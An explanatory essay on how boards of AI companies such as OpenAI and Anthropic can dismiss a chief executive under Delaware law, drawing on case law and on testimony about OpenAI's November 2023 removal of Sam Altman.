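# Removing the chief executive of an AI company: board power, resistance, and how commitments can be checked

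## Who can dismiss a chief executive, and why AI companies are unusual

A company's chief executive normally answers to its board of directors, which holds legal authority over the company and can dismiss the people who run it. Boards mostly use that power for ordinary reasons, such as poor results or lost trust. At a few companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, the power is also meant to protect the public. The leaders of these companies say their technology could do great harm to people who own no part of the business, and some have pointed to the board's power to dismiss executives as a safeguard.

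On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Within five days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Altman did not dispute the board's right to act. "This is the structure," he said of his reaction at the time, adding that the board had "all of the power" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*). When does a board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive work in practice, and what could a board, a chief executive or an outsider do beforehand to make it work?

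### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders own a company, and their main power over it is to elect the directors. The directors, meeting as a board, oversee the business and appoint its senior managers, who are legally called officers. The chief executive is the most senior officer. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out this division of labour in statute. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and officers hold their posts on terms set by the board or the company's bylaws (its internal rules).

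Chief executives often sit on the board. Dario Amodei sits on Anthropic's board, and Altman sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Elon Musk chairs the board of SpaceX, which counts as an AI company here because it owns the developer xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

A Delaware board can dismiss its chief executive, but it cannot remove a director. Only shareholders can do that, a rule the state's Court of Chancery repeated in 2010 in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, according to Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation*. A dismissed chief executive who is also a director may therefore keep a vote on the board. Nonprofits have no shareholders, so their rules can differ. In 2023 OpenAI's directors also removed their chair, Greg Brockman, from the board, as Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking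 permission*.

### Two routes to removal

The board can dismiss the chief executive directly. Alternatively, whoever elects the board can replace directors until a majority will do it.

Shareholders usually need this second, longer route because they cannot dismiss an officer themselves. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (July 2015), a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that gave shareholders that power, reasoning that it would "unduly interfere with directors' management prerogatives". The law firm Hodgson Russ explains, in a piece also titled *Gorman v. Salamone*, that a company can still reserve the power to shareholders in its charter, the founding document it files with the state.

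Suppose a company has seven directors: the chief executive and six people who do not work there. Under Delaware's default rules, a board meeting needs four of the seven, and a majority of those present decides. If everyone attends, dismissal takes four votes, presumably all from the other six directors. If only four directors attend, three votes are enough. The board must hold a meeting, which can be a conference call, because acting without one requires every director's consent, including the chief executive's.

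If only two of the six wanted a change, the motion would fail by five votes to two. A shareholder with a majority of the shareholder votes could then remove two of the five opponents, without giving any reason, and elect two people who support the change. The new board would pass the motion by four votes to three.

Charters and bylaws can slow shareholders' efforts to replace a board. Some companies stagger their boards, so that only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. By default, shareholders of a Delaware company with a staggered board can remove a director mid-term only for cause (roughly, serious misconduct). If a seven-seat board is split into groups of two, two and three, shareholders who start with no allies on the board need at least two annual elections to win a majority of four. A charter can also let different shareholders elect different seats. If one holder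 elects four directors and another elects three, only the first can build a majority alone, and the second cannot remove the first's directors without cause.

A chief executive who personally controls most of the shareholder votes can also use the second route to reverse a dismissal. Suppose four of the seven directors vote to dismiss. The chief executive can replace two of the four with allies and be reinstated by five votes to two. This power ordinarily protects controlling founders. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, who said that removal is usually a decision for the board and that "controllers rely on their power to replace the board". Musk has stronger protection at SpaceX. According to the filing reviewed for the article, only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him as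 chief executive or chairman, and he controls that class, so neither route can remove him without his consent.

A board's power to dismiss is therefore only as secure as the directors' own seats.

### How AI companies depart from the ordinary pattern

The leading AI companies have changed who elects the directors, whose interests the directors must weigh, or both.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other groups only as far as that serves the shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both PBCs.

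A *nonprofit parent* is an organisation without owners that controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI Group but appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so the decision to replace that board would fall largely to its own members.

A *trust that elects directors* can have similar power without any claim on the profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of shares that let it elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven).

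*Super-voting shares* carry more votes than their economic stake would justify. In SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, insiders' shares have ten votes each and the public's have one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a single share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The share belongs to the Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders formed to hold it.

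Founder control is common in technology, but companies very rarely raise money from investors while giving power to people who may put a mission ahead of those investors' returns. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) looked for companies where self-appointed guardians of a mission can overrule investors whose interests sharply conflict with it. They found three: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Bosch and Patagonia also have mission-minded controllers, but no outside investors for them to overrule. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their interests largely coincide with the controller's mission.

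In 2023, OpenAI's investors could not replace its directors, who chose their own successors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board and no vote in choosing directors.

### Why removability counts as a safety measure

Many companies can harm outsiders, and the usual remedy is regulation. AI companies differ in the scale of the harm they themselves describe. Anthropic warned prospective investors that advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", a line quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Fried and Reiter are sceptical of mission guardians, but they accept that AI could pose a major threat to humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology. They can see why people would want a check inside the company.

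The PBC form does not give the people who would suffer the harm a vote in the company. Directors owe outsiders no duty based on the public benefit, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing of interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic is being reckless therefore cannot sue under this rule without first buying enough stock.

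The chief executive makes some of the decisions that could determine whether the harm occurs. Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, Stokel-Walker notes, Altman or someone designated in his place makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release. If a chief executive keeps getting such judgments wrong, and the people at risk can neither vote nor sue, replacing the chief executive is one of the few corrections available from inside the company. Shareholders might eventually do this to protect their investment, but a board with a wider duty could do it sooner, even when it costs the shareholders money.

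Altman made a version of this argument in June 2023, five months before his dismissal. When someone at a conference asked whether the world should trust him, he said that it should not, that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that he held no super-voting shares. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he said, as quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*.

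### The case for a founder who stays

Investors may see the same power as a risk. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel in the days after Altman's dismissal whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not.

Another argument against easy removal rests on the mission rather than on money. A founder who wrote the mission down, and has turned away business for it, may defend it better than directors who arrived later or shareholders who bought in for the returns. Anthropic makes this case for its seven co-founders, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing quoted in The Straits Times's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). They left OpenAI together, have stayed together since, and have pledged 80% of their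 equity to charity. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out that Anthropic has also long worried about AI falling into authoritarian or criminal hands. A company whose leadership is easy to change may be easier to capture.

Fried and Reiter add evidence that guardians can damage what they are meant to protect. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. This worked quietly for about two decades. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.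 Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman ended with nearly all of the original directors gone and, eventually, prominent safety-minded researchers leaving to start possible competitors.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from two failures among three companies, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with such directors at OpenAI. Most critics worry instead that guardians will do too little because they will give in to investors, founders and staff who own shares. The events of 2023 fit both accounts, since the board acted drastically and then gave in.

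The founder argument is a good reason to shield a founder from shareholders who want quicker profits, but a much weaker reason to shield one from directors who have no money at stake. Those directors' job includes noticing when the founder's judgment has slipped, which a founder is badly placed to notice alone. Anthropic's structure combines both ideas, since a trust elects most of the board while the founders outvote everyone else on general shareholder matters. It is less clear which would prevail in a dispute. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge for as long as enough of them stay, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

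## The legal power to dismiss and the duties that go with it

Delaware law has no special procedure for dismissing a chief executive, so directors rely on several sections of the state's General Corporation Law and on their own charter and bylaws. If someone contests the dismissal, a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, decides who holds the office. These disputes are often more about how the directors used their power than whether they had it.

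### The steps of a valid dismissal

The directors' authority comes from two sections of the Delaware Code, as it stood in July 2026. Section 141 puts the company's affairs under the board's direction, and section 142 allows an officer's term to end early through resignation or removal. Neither section requires the board to give a reason for removing an officer. The board also fills the vacancy unless the bylaws provide otherwise, so it can dismiss a chief executive and appoint a successor in one resolution.

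Directors will usually want evidence before dismissing a chief executive, who manages most of the people who could supply it. Under section 220 of the Delaware Code, any director may inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the company refuses and the director sues, the company must persuade a judge that the purpose is improper. The right is useful when a chief executive is evasive, but going to court to enforce it reveals the dispute.

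The directors then need to meet. Bylaws usually distinguish regular meetings, which the board holds on a set schedule, from special meetings, which are called when business comes up in between. Directors have no right to notice of a regular meeting, but a special meeting is unlawful unless every director has had notice. Under section 229, a director who attends a meeting gives up any complaint about missing notice, unless he or she came to object and did so at the start.

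By default, the quorum and the vote required are both simple majorities, but a company can change them. Bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the seats. On a seven-seat board, three directors could then hold a valid meeting and two of them could carry a dismissal. Bylaws can also raise the vote required, and a charter can give some directors more votes than others. The board may delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, which can leave the chief executive's allies out of the discussion. An outsider who only counts seats may therefore misjudge who has the power to dismiss the chief executive.

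A bylaw can make a chief executive harder to dismiss, but it cannot raise the vote shareholders need to remove a director. The Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required two-thirds of shareholders to agree to a removal, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017).

If someone disputes the dismissal, section 225 lets a shareholder, a director, or an officer whose own position is in doubt ask the Court of Chancery to rule on who holds the office. The judge decides little beyond that question. In *Ghatty v. Mudili*, Will (2025) declined to consider arguments about Indian ownership law and broken covenants because they fell outside that scope.

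These cases move quickly for litigation. The plaintiffs in *Ghatty* sued on June 3, 2025, had a half-day trial on August 1 and received a decision on October 21. *Dalby v. Kastner* went to trial less than three months after the complaint, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership* (2025). That is still slow compared with OpenAI's 2023 crisis, which lasted five days. A judge can order interim arrangements while a case is pending, but the final ruling may come months after staff and investors have taken sides.

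### *Klaassen v. Allegro* and the use of surprise

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas company that makes energy-trading software, in 1984 and ran it for 28 years. Investors put $40 million into the company in 2007 and 2008. Allegro had projected revenue of $85 million for 2010 but took in less than $35 million. The investors' two directors were also frustrated that Klaassen did not give the board accurate information.

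According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014), the other four directors agreed in October 2012 to replace Klaassen at the regular board meeting on November 1. They held two calls to prepare and had a law firm draft the resolution. They did not warn him because they worried about how he would react while he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. One of them, Raymond Hood, gave him a false reason for inviting the company's general counsel. Near the end of the meeting, the four asked Klaassen to leave the room, confirmed their decision, called him back and voted. He abstained, and Hood became interim chief executive.

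Klaassen sued seven months later, arguing that the directors should have given him notice and had deceived him. The notice argument failed. Directors have no right to advance notice of what a regular meeting will discuss, and the earlier calls were not board meetings because the directors took no official action on them.

The court said that Delaware judges do not approve of running a company by deceit, but it did not decide whether these directors had done so. Even if they had, the dismissal would be at most *voidable* (in effect until a judge undoes it), not *void* (without effect from the start). People can lose the right to challenge a voidable act by going along with it, and Klaassen had gone along with this one. He helped Hood settle in, negotiated to become a consultant reporting to him, and signed a document taking Hood off the audit committee because Hood was now chief executive.

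Klaassen also held a majority of the shareholder votes, and on the day he sued he tried to use them to remove two directors and elect three. But his agreement with the investors divided up the board seats, and the trial court upheld only one of the removals and one of the elections. A founder with most of the votes may still be unable to reverse a dismissal if other documents limit which seats those votes can fill.

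*Klaassen* settled the rule for regular meetings only. At Altumind, a small IT services company, three of the five directors voted at a special meeting in March 2025 to remove the other two as officers. The president had given far more than the three days' notice the bylaws required, but the agenda did not mention removal and proposed a bigger role for one of the two men. Will called this a "bait-and-switch" and ruled that both remained officers. The three directors had argued that notice of the removal would have made no difference because the other two could not have blocked the vote. The judge answered that the two men had still lost the chance to consult a lawyer or win over a colleague.

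A board that wants to remove the chief executive without warning should therefore do so at a regular meeting. The notice for a special meeting must at least indicate that a removal vote is coming, which gives a chief executive with a board seat some days to organise resistance. A board that meets every month on a fixed schedule never has to wait more than a few weeks for its next regular meeting.

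Dismissed executives must not deceive their fellow directors either. The software company QLess fired its chief executive, Alex Bäcker, but he regained his job at an "ambush" meeting where he and his father, whom he had appointed as a director, briefly outnumbered the third director. Reynolds (2021), in *Delaware High Court Agrees Proof of Director Deception Is Enough*, reports that Bäcker did nothing technically illegal at the meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court still upheld a ruling that undid the takeover, because he had breached his fiduciary duty by using deception to regain control.

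### *Gorman v. Salamone* and the shareholder's shortcut

John Gorman, the majority shareholder of Westech Financial, tried to bypass the directors. In July 2014, during a longer fight over the company, he used his votes to amend the bylaws so that shareholders could remove and replace officers. He then purported to dismiss the chief executive, Salamone.

Gorman relied on section 142, under which officers serve for terms "prescribed by the bylaws", as JD Supra's *Does the Power to Choose Not Include* explains. The argument was that if a bylaw can fix an officer's term, it can also let shareholders end it. Vice Chancellor John Noble rejected this because, under section 141, only the statute or the charter can take management away from the directors. That left Gorman to seek control through board elections, which Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to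 Appoint Officers* (2015) calls an "admittedly indirect manner" of control.

Leaving the dismissal to new directors, rather than to the shareholders who elected them, has a purpose. Directors owe their duties to the company as a whole, including the shareholders who voted against them, so the new directors must decide for themselves whether the dismissal is right.

### What directors owe the company when they decide

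Directors have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. Delaware judges treat oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Since the 1996 *Caremark* decision, they have expected directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and not to ignore its warnings.

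A director who knew that a chief executive was hiding violations of safety law, and did nothing, could breach that duty. Plaintiffs seldom win such cases because they must show bad faith. Judges also apply the duty more readily to lawbreaking than to dangerous but legal business risks, and many of the decisions that worry critics of AI companies are legal.

The *business judgment rule* protects decisions by directors who are informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. A judge presumes the decision was proper and does not ask whether it was wise.

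Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, applied the rule to the dismissal of a successful chief executive. Arthur T. Demoulas had run Market Basket, a chain of ninety New England supermarkets, profitably for nearly two decades. He saw little need for a board, and told the directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company." In spring 2025 the three outside directors on the five-member board heard that his lieutenants were preparing a staff walkout and a customer boycott. The three formed an executive committee, which kept his remaining ally out of their deliberations, and suspended Demoulas while a law firm investigated. They dismissed him after mediation failed.

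Demoulas argued that the three directors had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters, who together held a majority of the votes and had put them on the board. He had to prove this and could not. Laster accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had not dismissed him over problems with the business. But running the business well is only part of a chief executive's job, and directors may also consider resistance to oversight. They may also consult the shareholders who elected them without becoming those shareholders' agents.

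The same reasoning should protect an AI company's directors if they dismiss a commercially successful chief executive for withholding safety information from them. It should also protect directors who investigate and decide to keep the chief executive, so the rule allows a board to act but gives it no incentive to do so.

### Whom directors serve, and who can sue them

The duties have the same names in every kind of company, but they point towards different people.

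| | Ordinary company | PBC | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom directors serve | The company, for the benefit of its shareholders | A balance of shareholders' returns, the people the company affects and a stated public benefit | The charitable purpose |
| Who can sue over a breach | The company, or shareholders on its behalf | The same, but a suit about the balance needs 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | The state attorney general, the charity itself and its members, if it has any |

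The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 sat on a charity's board, so their duty was to its mission, not to Microsoft's returns. Directors of an ordinary company would have had to justify the same dismissal as good for shareholders, at least in the long run.

A Delaware judge ruled directly on the duties of a PBC's directors for the first time on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. A private PBC needed cash and borrowed it from two existing investors. Converting the debt into shares would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, mainly alleging that they had not properly checked whether better offers were available.

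The court dismissed the suit. When directors of an ordinary company sell control, they must seek the best value for shareholders, but directors of a PBC must balance all three sets of interests. The judge also applied a safe harbour in the PBC statute, under which a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The judge read the last condition as excluding only corporate waste, roughly a decision so one-sided that it amounts to giving the company's assets away.

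If judges extend that reasoning to dismissals, the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI Group could remove a chief executive over safety with little risk of losing a lawsuit, even if the removal cost shareholders heavily. They would face about as little risk if they decided that the company's commercial success justified keeping the person. But *Drakes Landing* concerned a financing, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes that court decisions on the duties of PBC directors and officers remain scarce.

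The 2% threshold applies only to suits over the directors' balancing duty. Any shareholder, however small their stake, can bring a section 225 case over who holds an office. The OpenAI Foundation easily meets the threshold but has little need to sue, since it can replace OpenAI Group's directors.

The attorney general enforces a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers* lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a corporation from doing unauthorised business, or to dissolve it. Anyone who asks the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian for a deadlocked charity must also send the attorney general a copy of the request within a week. These provisions do not allow the attorney general to dismiss a chief executive directly. A member of the public who fears what OpenAI is building can complain to the attorney general, but generally cannot sue the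 foundation's directors for neglecting their mission.

### The chief executive's own duties

The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the company the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight. A chief executive must therefore give the board the information it needs, carry out its lawful decisions and report serious problems.

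Dismissal ends the duties of the office, but the former chief executive remains liable for earlier conduct and bound by contractual promises such as confidentiality. A former chief executive who keeps a board seat also keeps a director's duties and the right to inspect the company's records. At an AI company, a chief executive dismissed over safety could use that right to ask for the safety records. Only the shareholders or a judge can remove such a director. Under section 225, a judge can do so only if the director has been convicted of a felony connected with the director's duties, or if an earlier judgment found that the director breached the duty of loyalty. The judge must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

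A chief executive who disagrees with the board can lawfully argue with the directors, vote personal shares, ask shareholders to elect a different board or go to court. A former chief executive can criticise the decision truthfully in public and take another job, unless a contract forbids it. Staff can resign in protest, and investors can say they have lost confidence.

Deceiving fellow directors, as Bäcker did, is a breach of duty, and so is using the company's money or secrets to defend one's own job. A staff walkout is harder to classify because it matters who organises it. In *Science Accessories v. Summagraphics* (1980), a case about employees who left to compete with their employer, the Delaware Supreme Court gave a conspiracy to cause a mass resignation of key staff as an example of misconduct. A chief executive who organises a walkout while still in office, to make dismissal too damaging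 for the company, is probably breaching the duty of loyalty, but commits no breach if the staff organise it themselves.

Under section 141, the directors decide what is good for the company. An officer who disagrees can try to change their minds or have shareholders replace them, but the duty of loyalty does not allow the officer to damage the company until the directors give in. This applies even if a chief executive believes, sincerely and perhaps correctly, that the board is about to wreck the company and that rallying the staff is loyal because the duty is owed to the company and not to the board.

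Proving who organised a walkout is difficult. When an earlier Market Basket board dismissed Demoulas in 2014, a walkout and boycott lasting weeks cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The protests ended with Demoulas back in charge, after he and his sisters agreed to buy out the relatives behind his removal. He said he had nothing to do with the protests. Laster found that he had never ordered anyone to lock the stores, but had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether the managers would lock them if the other side of the family fired him. The judge attributed his denial to "efforts at plausible deniability".

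There are also few rulings on chief executives who fight a dismissal through staff or clients. While still a director, Klaassen told ExxonMobil, a major client, that Allegro had become "dysfunctional", and he criticised its management at events he held for employees. After his suspension in 2025, Demoulas used intermediaries to run a social media campaign against the directors, including a website that posted their contact details and led to death threats. Both men lost, but both lawsuits were about whether the directors had acted properly, so there is little precedent to deter other chief executives from similar campaigns.

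### How far a board can contract away its freedom

A founder who wants more security can ask the company to sign an agreement limiting the board's freedom. Ken Moelis did this when he took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public. The agreement required the board to get his approval before taking almost any action and in effect let him choose most of the directors, according to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*. In 2024 the Court of Chancery held that significant parts of the agreement violated section 141.

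The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2026 without deciding whether the terms broke the law. It found them voidable, not void, because the company could have achieved the same result by amending its charter, as Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* explains. The pension fund had waited too long to sue, nearly nine years.

By then the legislature had changed the law. Section 122(18), added in 2024, lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder not to take certain actions, or to take them only with that shareholder's consent. A judge can enforce the promise against the company unless it conflicts with the charter or would be illegal in a charter. Since a charter can reserve the dismissal of officers to shareholders, a company could probably promise a founder who owns shares that it will not dismiss the founder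 without the founder's consent. Lawyers disagree about whether the amendment applies to older agreements. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* describes it as retroactive except for lawsuits already pending or finished, while Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* describes it as not retroactive.

The founder must sign such an agreement as a shareholder. Contracts that give an officer authority to act for the company remain subject to section 141, so a hired chief executive cannot get the same veto through an employment contract. A board can still dismiss a chief executive one year into a five-year contract, though the company may owe money.

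The severance terms in a chief executive's contract determine how much the company owes after a dismissal. Suppose a contract promises $4 million in pay and early ownership of $30 million in shares unless the dismissal is for "cause", which such contracts often define as fraud, serious misconduct or deliberate breach. The board can still dismiss the chief executive without cause at its next meeting, but the company will owe $34 million. If the company can prove cause, it will owe little or nothing. Directors who have only lost trust in the chief executive may not have cause, and should expect the company to pay. At a leading AI company, that sum would be small compared with the cost of losing the research staff. Terms that cancel a chief executive's unvested shares on dismissal save the company money, but they also give the chief executive another reason to resist.

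## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023 a charity with six directors controlled OpenAI. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

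These directors said little at the time about why they dismissed Altman. Much more came out in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought in 2024 and lost in May 2026. Most of the main participants testified under oath, but they were recalling events from about two years earlier, and few of them were neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the affair. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

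### The case against Altman

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the unsealed pages of his testimony, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He took his concerns to the three non-employee directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots.

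Sutskever sent a 52-page memo only to those three directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

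Most of the screenshots and several of the allegations came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. The memo said, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model called GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this, and by the time of his deposition he realised he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

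The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not recall discussing such interviews with the directors. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman under oath. She testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Although the directors had relied heavily on her account, she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She called her concerns "completely management related" in testimony quoted by Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

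The directors also had evidence that did not come from Murati or Sutskever. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's courtroom report, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. McCauley gave the same account of the launch. Shivon Zilis, a former director and the mother of four of Musk's children, said the whole board had been extremely concerned about hearing nothing beforehand.

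Toner also described how the board learned that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, an investment vehicle that carried the company's name and used its engineers' time. D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner, emailed his colleagues, and learned from the replies that Altman owned it. Altman had not told the board, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

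Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes the part of McCauley's deposition in which she confirmed six incidents behind the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which the directors came to doubt.
- He did not tell them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety review.
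- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

Four of the six allegations involve safety procedures or expertise, but none is that OpenAI released a dangerous product. The directors complained that they could not supervise safety, or anything else, if they could not believe what the chief executive told them.

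### A contest over board seats

While the directors were losing trust in Altman, they were also arguing with him about who should sit on the board. They had considered several AI safety researchers for vacant seats, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background, and that he contributed significantly to a deadlock.

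In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest and should probably leave. D'Angelo's company sold a product built on other companies' language models, including OpenAI's. The directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which D'Angelo's company was not doing. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason for removing him. She concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director. Toner also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director he expected to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

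These accounts come from directors who voted against Altman, but the vote count explains why both sides cared so much about individual seats. With six directors present, a dismissal needed four votes, and Altman and Brockman could be expected to oppose it. If an ally of Altman had replaced any of the other four, the vote would have tied three to three and the motion would have failed. Toner's seat was in question. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He talked to Altman about her leaving the board and at one point supported it, a few weeks before he needed her vote to dismiss Altman.

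### The vote and the announcement

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, four of the board's six members, signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. By default, directors acting without a meeting must be unanimous, but a nonprofit's charter can waive that rule. The four also removed Altman and Brockman from the board, leaving themselves as its only members.

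The directors who removed Altman told very few people beforehand. Sutskever testified that he had talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Fortune (2023) cited reports that the news startled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who immediately began planning to get Altman reinstated.

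When the directors publicly announced Altman's dismissal on Friday, November 17, they said he had not been "consistently candid" but gave no example. They did not mention the memo, the start-up fund or ChatGPT, or say that two of the company's most senior executives had supplied evidence. On Sunday they added that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, again without an example.

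Any detailed explanation would probably have exposed Murati as a source just as she took charge. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal. Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The directors were counting on her public support to make the dismissal credible, but she was waiting for them to make it credible first. According to Field, Toner complained that Murati held back to see who would win and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

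### Friday to Wednesday

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley and other directors heard reports after the announcement that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". McCauley's testimony is second-hand, and it does not establish who made the calls or how many there were.

According to Sutskever, Toner told the other directors that weekend, most likely on Saturday, November 18, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever strongly opposed a merger, but he remembered Toner as the most supportive of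 the directors and none of the other three as opposed. If he is right, the board was considering handing the company to a competitor about a day after announcing the dismissal, which suggests that it had no firm plan for who would run OpenAI.

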